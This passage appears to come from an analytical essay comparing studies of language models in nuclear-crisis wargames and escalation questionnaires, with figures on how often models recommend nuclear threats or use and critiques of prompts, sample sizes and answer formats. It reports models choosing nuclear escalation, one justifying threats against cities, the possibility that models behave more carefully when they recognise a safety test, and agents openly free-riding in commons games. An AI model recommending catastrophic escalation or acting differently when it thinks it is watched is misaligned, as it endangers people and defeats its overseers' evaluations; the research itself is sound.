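Jensen and colleagues use a narrower definition and get much lower figures. Two specialists in international relations wrote 76 scenarios about crises and conflicts, with real nuclear-armed states as the decision-makers. Eight models from American and Chinese developers chose among five answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times with the answers in random order. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the two nuclear answers together ranged from 8% of responses for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

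Part of the gap between 95% and less than 2% arises because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count answers. The games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, independently on each turn, would do so at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games, and at least one of two such models would do so in about 46%. The remaining difference is large. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and it crossed Payne's threshold in every game with a deadline. An opponent that responds, a losing position and a deadline evidently affect the models' choices in ways that single questions do not capture.

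Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58% of its answers, and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. An average severity score for Gemini could have been misleading, because its many peaceful recommendations would have offset its few catastrophic ones.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation, and on 24% (42% for DeepSeek) a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When the same scenario was posed with different states, the average rate of nuclear recommendations was 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may reflect real doctrine, since some states threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.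 But a government that asked such a system only once would not know how much of its advice was due to chance, and a rival trying to predict that government would know even less.

### Prompts, rules and small samples

No model conceded in Payne's tournament, but this is weaker evidence of bargaining failure than it sounds, because the rules made concession a poor move. A side that took weaker action than its rival generally lost territory, territory decided the winner, and the players had no way to sign an agreement dividing it. In the theory of war described earlier, both sides prefer some settlement to fighting, but in this game any change in the split of territory that helped one side hurt the other. The outcome counts as mutual destruction only if one includes the simulated deaths, which the scoring ignored.

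The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, losing meant the end of the government and imprisonment or execution for its leaders. Even the scenario about allies included a warning that backing down would set off a wave of defections. In one game Claude justified a threat against cities by citing its role as aggressor and a line in its instructions about an opportunity that might not come again. A model that follows such instructions may be playing its assigned role well, in which case its behaviour reveals little about how it would advise a government that wanted to avoid war.

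The prompts cannot account for everything, since models given the same scenario behaved very differently. Payne also had each model play both sides, and its style persisted. He suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training that rewards answers human raters like, and that the pressure of a deadline can overcome it, but he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. The comparison between games with and without deadlines is also uncertain, because the deadlines came with different stories. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, all among the eight with deadlines. If deadlines had made no difference to its chances, all six wins would have fallen among those eight games about 3% of the time. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the deadline or the threat of execution mattered.

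Twenty-one games are far too few to measure how often rare events occur. Claude never reached the highest rung in the 14 games Payne counts for it, but a model that reached it in 19% of its games would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 14. The tournament can show that nuclear escalation is easy to produce in this setting, but not that any model would reliably stop short of all-out war. It also covers only three models, and developers have since released more capable ones.

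Nobody knows how far the models treated these scenarios as real. A story about State Alpha and State Beta with a menu of attacks looks like a strategy game, and a model that takes it for one may play to win. A model that recognises a safety test may behave more carefully than it would in real use. The same problem affects the commons games, since a public goods game is a textbook exercise. Some o1-mini agents refer openly to the standard strategy of free-riding in their explanations.

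A fixed list of answers can make a model look less cooperative than it is. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added as an option. On questions about arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. When the only options were "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. Some of those refusals may have been attempts to bargain.
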